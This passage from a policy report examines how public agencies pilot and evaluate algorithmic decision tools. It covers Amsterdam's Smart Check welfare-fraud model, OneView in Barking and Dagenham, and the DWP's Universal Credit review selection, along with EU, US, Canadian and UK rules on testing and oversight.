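| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

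The third measure is the product of the first two:

share of group wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

For non-Dutch applicants this is 53.0% × 33.3% = 17.7%. A flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, but the model flagged so many more non-Dutch applicants that a larger share of them faced a needless investigation. The city chose to equalise this third measure to spread needless investigations evenly, which is sensible for a system whose main harm is the investigation itself. However, when groups differ in the share of applications that need investigating, narrowing the gap on one measure usually widens it on another.

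On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as those with Western ones. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do. They had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from non-Western nationals and more to those from Western nationals. For the other applications, they did the reverse. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between men and women remained, and the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, grew.

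### The live pilot

Nearly 1,600 applications went through Smart Check in the live pilot. Sources differ on the pilot's dates (April to July, April to August or June to August 2023) and its design. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the algorithm, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving the city nothing to compare it with.

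The city's entry for the system in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, helps to explain the difference. The algorithm labelled every application, and an enforcement officer then checked whether the flagged ones deserved investigation. Other staff could still refer an application that it hadn't flagged. Staff had training and written instructions on avoiding automation bias. But apparently nobody screened the same applications without seeing the label. If that is right, the pilot had no baseline from the same months.

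The missing baseline may also explain why accounts of the results conflict. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations, not fewer as intended, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. But the research website Openresearch.amsterdam reports that in the city's final evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse's account is more convincing because the journalists published their data and explained a likely cause. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the model's threshold for flagging someone was probably too low. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

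The bias was harder to fix. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others, the reverse of the original model's errors. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed "enormous bias". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that political pressure was growing. The city council backed his decision the following April.

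According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the bias analysis was inconclusive, and the city stopped because it could not rule out unintended discrimination "with certainty". No trial could meet that standard, and a pilot of this size could not measure even moderate bias well. Suppose the 1,600 applications came from equal numbers of men and women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. With only 800 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the city would have needed about 3,200 people in each group, or four times as many applications.

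The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which might have supplied roughly that number. The city could have done this calculation before the pilot, chosen the largest gap it would tolerate, and then either planned for enough applications or concluded that it could not test the model properly.

### Did the pilot work?

On one view, the pilot served its purpose. The city tried the system on a limited number of people, found that it fell short and stopped it within months. It spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, which is a lot for a project with no product but little compared with the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. De Koning said the city had meant to find out whether Smart Check worked, not to continue whatever the results.

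The opposing view is that the system should never have been used on real applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought its problems were impossible to fix. Reweighting by nationality could still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain neighbourhoods, and such biases would be hard to detect. He also asked whether a city may legitimately use data about past behaviour to judge what people will do in future. The Participation Council had raised a similar objection about fundamental rights more than a year before the pilot.

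Both views are partly right. The city deserves credit for stopping, but it could have learned most of the same things without live decisions. It had already tested the model safely by having experts re-investigate flagged applications without consequences. Repeating this with the reweighted model on a few months of new applications would probably have revealed the same excess of flags and the same reversed bias, and the city would have delayed or cancelled the live pilot.

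The objection about rights would apply even to an accurate model, so no trial could have answered it. The elected council should have voted on that question before the developers started work. Elisabeth IJmker, a councillor, complained that the council was merely "being informed".

Stopping Smart Check also sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this a decision too, though it looked like "no decision". He has a point, and an agency should hold the existing process to the same pass marks as the new one. City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to councillors that seems to date from 2024, describes a plan to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias affects enforcement. The plan is promising because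 random checks would show how common errors are in each group, which checks chosen by caseworkers or the model could not.

### OneView and the missing success criteria

The London Borough of Barking and Dagenham introduced its OneView platform without settling what would count as success. The platform, built by Xantura, combined records from social care, housing, benefits and schools. It gave staff case summaries and alerts about people at risk of events such as homelessness. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024) draws on interviews and observation at the council between May and September 2020, when the tools were already in use but ways to evaluate them were still being developed.

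Staff reactions to OneView depended on what it was used for. Staff valued it for finding residents at high risk from COVID-19, where the purpose was narrow and they could see which risk factors counted. Most of the frontline children's social care staff interviewed did not value its summaries and alerts, partly because they doubted the predictions. Without agreed criteria for success, nobody could tell whether the tool was bad, staff lacked training, or their caution was reasonable. The institute recommends that councils define success for each group affected and use these criteria to decide whether to expand a pilot.

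In the report's foreword, the council's chief executive, Fiona Taylor, warns against specifying too much in advance. She argues that the council could not have foreseen the pandemic, but already having the data in place let it contact vulnerable residents weeks before central government sent its own lists. She adds that the council has since changed the platform, its business case and its governance.

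This is a good argument for buying flexible infrastructure, but a weak one for doing without success criteria. The council could have written criteria for each use as it came up. For the pandemic list, it could have decided in an afternoon what share of high-risk residents staff should reach, and by when. Taylor also writes that the case summaries save hundreds of hours a month. That may be true, but any estimate of time saved needs a baseline.

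### Selecting Universal Credit claims for review

A British trial, apparently still under way in November 2026, raises the same problem on a much larger scale. The Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine learning model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, should undergo Targeted Case Review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will always make the decision on a selected claim. The department's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. The article gives no figure for the expected performance.

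The promise of a human decision applies only after a review begins, so it doesn't protect people from an unnecessary review, which can be intrusive and stressful even if their payments don't change. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, and that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and non-UK claimants. The department replies that reviews have already saved £1.7 billion, which supports carrying out reviews but not using a model to choose them.

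An obvious pass mark would be for the model to find errors in more than 21% of reviews, the rate under the existing method. The department could randomly assign each review slot to the model or to the existing method, then compare how often the reviews find an error. If the model raised the rate to 30%, about 365 reviews with each method would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Checking each group of claimants separately would take far more reviews, but a programme of this size can supply them.

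The department wants to keep some of the model's criteria secret so that fraudsters can't adapt to them. This may be justified, but it is no reason to withhold the pass marks or the results. Publishing the share of needless reviews among disabled claimants gives fraudsters almost no help in avoiding selection.

### What the rules require before use

Binding rules mostly demand tests of the software and arrangements for oversight. They rarely demand proof that staff make better decisions with the system.

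The European Union's AI Act (2024) treats software that assesses eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Article 9 requires developers to test such a system against measures and thresholds defined in advance. Article 14 requires them to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, including by staying aware of automation bias and overriding the output when needed. Public bodies must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Before first using the system, they must also assess its impact on fundamental rights under Article 27, including who could be harmed and how oversight will work. None of these articles expressly requires anyone to test whether an agency's own staff catch the system's errors.

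The Act also regulates real-world testing of high-risk systems before they go on the market. Under Article 60, the developer needs an approved plan and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. Participants must usually give informed consent. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to another six. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

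In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) covers federal agencies but not the states, which run unemployment benefits and child welfare. For high-impact AI, agencies must run tests before deployment that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and complete an impact assessment. They must also train and assess the people who operate the system and, where appropriate, seek feedback from users and the public. This comes closer to a test with users, but an agency could comply without ever comparing decisions made with and without the system. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to apply these practices. Small, time-limited pilots can be exempt from some of them, which makes an agency's own stopping rules more important.

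Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that federal departments use to support or replace an official's decision. A department must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before putting a system into service. The resulting impact level determines the safeguards, and at the higher levels a person must make the final decision. The directive also requires departments to test the data and model for unintended bias. Like the European and American rules, it doesn't require a trial with staff before a system is used.

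British non-statutory guidance goes further on this point but has less force, because councils can ignore it without breaking the law. The Department for Education tells councils to test both the tool's outputs and how people use it, first with historic data and then with live data, without yet affecting the public. Councils should ask whether staff trust the results and feel able to challenge them, and should redesign or drop a tool if there is no clear evidence that it works. But the guidance relies heavily on what users say, which is a poor measure of how many errors they catch.

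The College of Policing recommends randomised trials as the most robust way to measure a tool's impact. It tells evaluators to examine whether users exercise their own judgement or just accept the output, and to track what happens to the hours saved. The advice about users is good, but the evaluation takes place after a force has decided to roll the tool out further. An agency should do the same work earlier, when it is still easy to reject the tool.

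### When a result expires

A pilot's result applies only to the software version, staff and conditions tested. The approval should list these and state which changes would require a new test.

A new model version is the most common change, and vendors often present it as an improvement. Suppose the old version made 100 wrong recommendations a month and staff caught 70, so 30 got through. The new version makes only 50, but they are more plausible and staff catch only 15, so 35 get through even though the model makes half as many mistakes. The agency should run each new version on a fixed set of past cases and look at every recommendation that changes. If many change, or if the mistakes are of a new kind, it should repeat the seeded-error test with staff. The contract has to require the vendor to give notice of updates and let the agency keep the old version until it has finished testing the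 new one.

A new office may have different staff and cases. A tool might flag 80% of claims with errors and 10% of correct ones. In an office where 20% of claims contain errors, 1,000 claims would produce 160 right flags and 80 wrong ones, so two flags in three would be right. In an office where only 5% contain errors, the same tool would produce 40 right flags and 95 wrong ones, so fewer than one in three would be right. Officers there may soon learn to ignore it. A silent run of a few weeks would show the difference before anyone relied on the flags.

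A pilot result may no longer hold if caseloads rise, even if the software stays the same, because officers with less time for each case will probably catch fewer errors. If the agency tested staff under a tighter time limit during the pilot, it can check whether they still caught enough errors to meet the pass mark. Otherwise it should treat the time allowed per case in the pilot as a minimum, and send fewer cases through the tool when staff can't spend that long on each one.

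A change in the law can immediately invalidate a test result. If parliament raises the amount of savings a claimant may have, a model trained on old decisions will keep recommending refusals under the old limit. Staff who haven't learned the new rule may follow these recommendations. The agency should switch off the affected recommendations on the day the law changes, and restore them only after testing the updated tool on cases decided under the new rule.

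The Department for Education advises councils to monitor a tool more often just after deployment, for example monthly, and to revisit its ethical risks and impact assessments if they extend it to new areas or add data. Approval should also expire, perhaps after a year, because staff habits change even when nothing else does. If nobody has repeated the tests by then, the agency should switch the system off until someone has.
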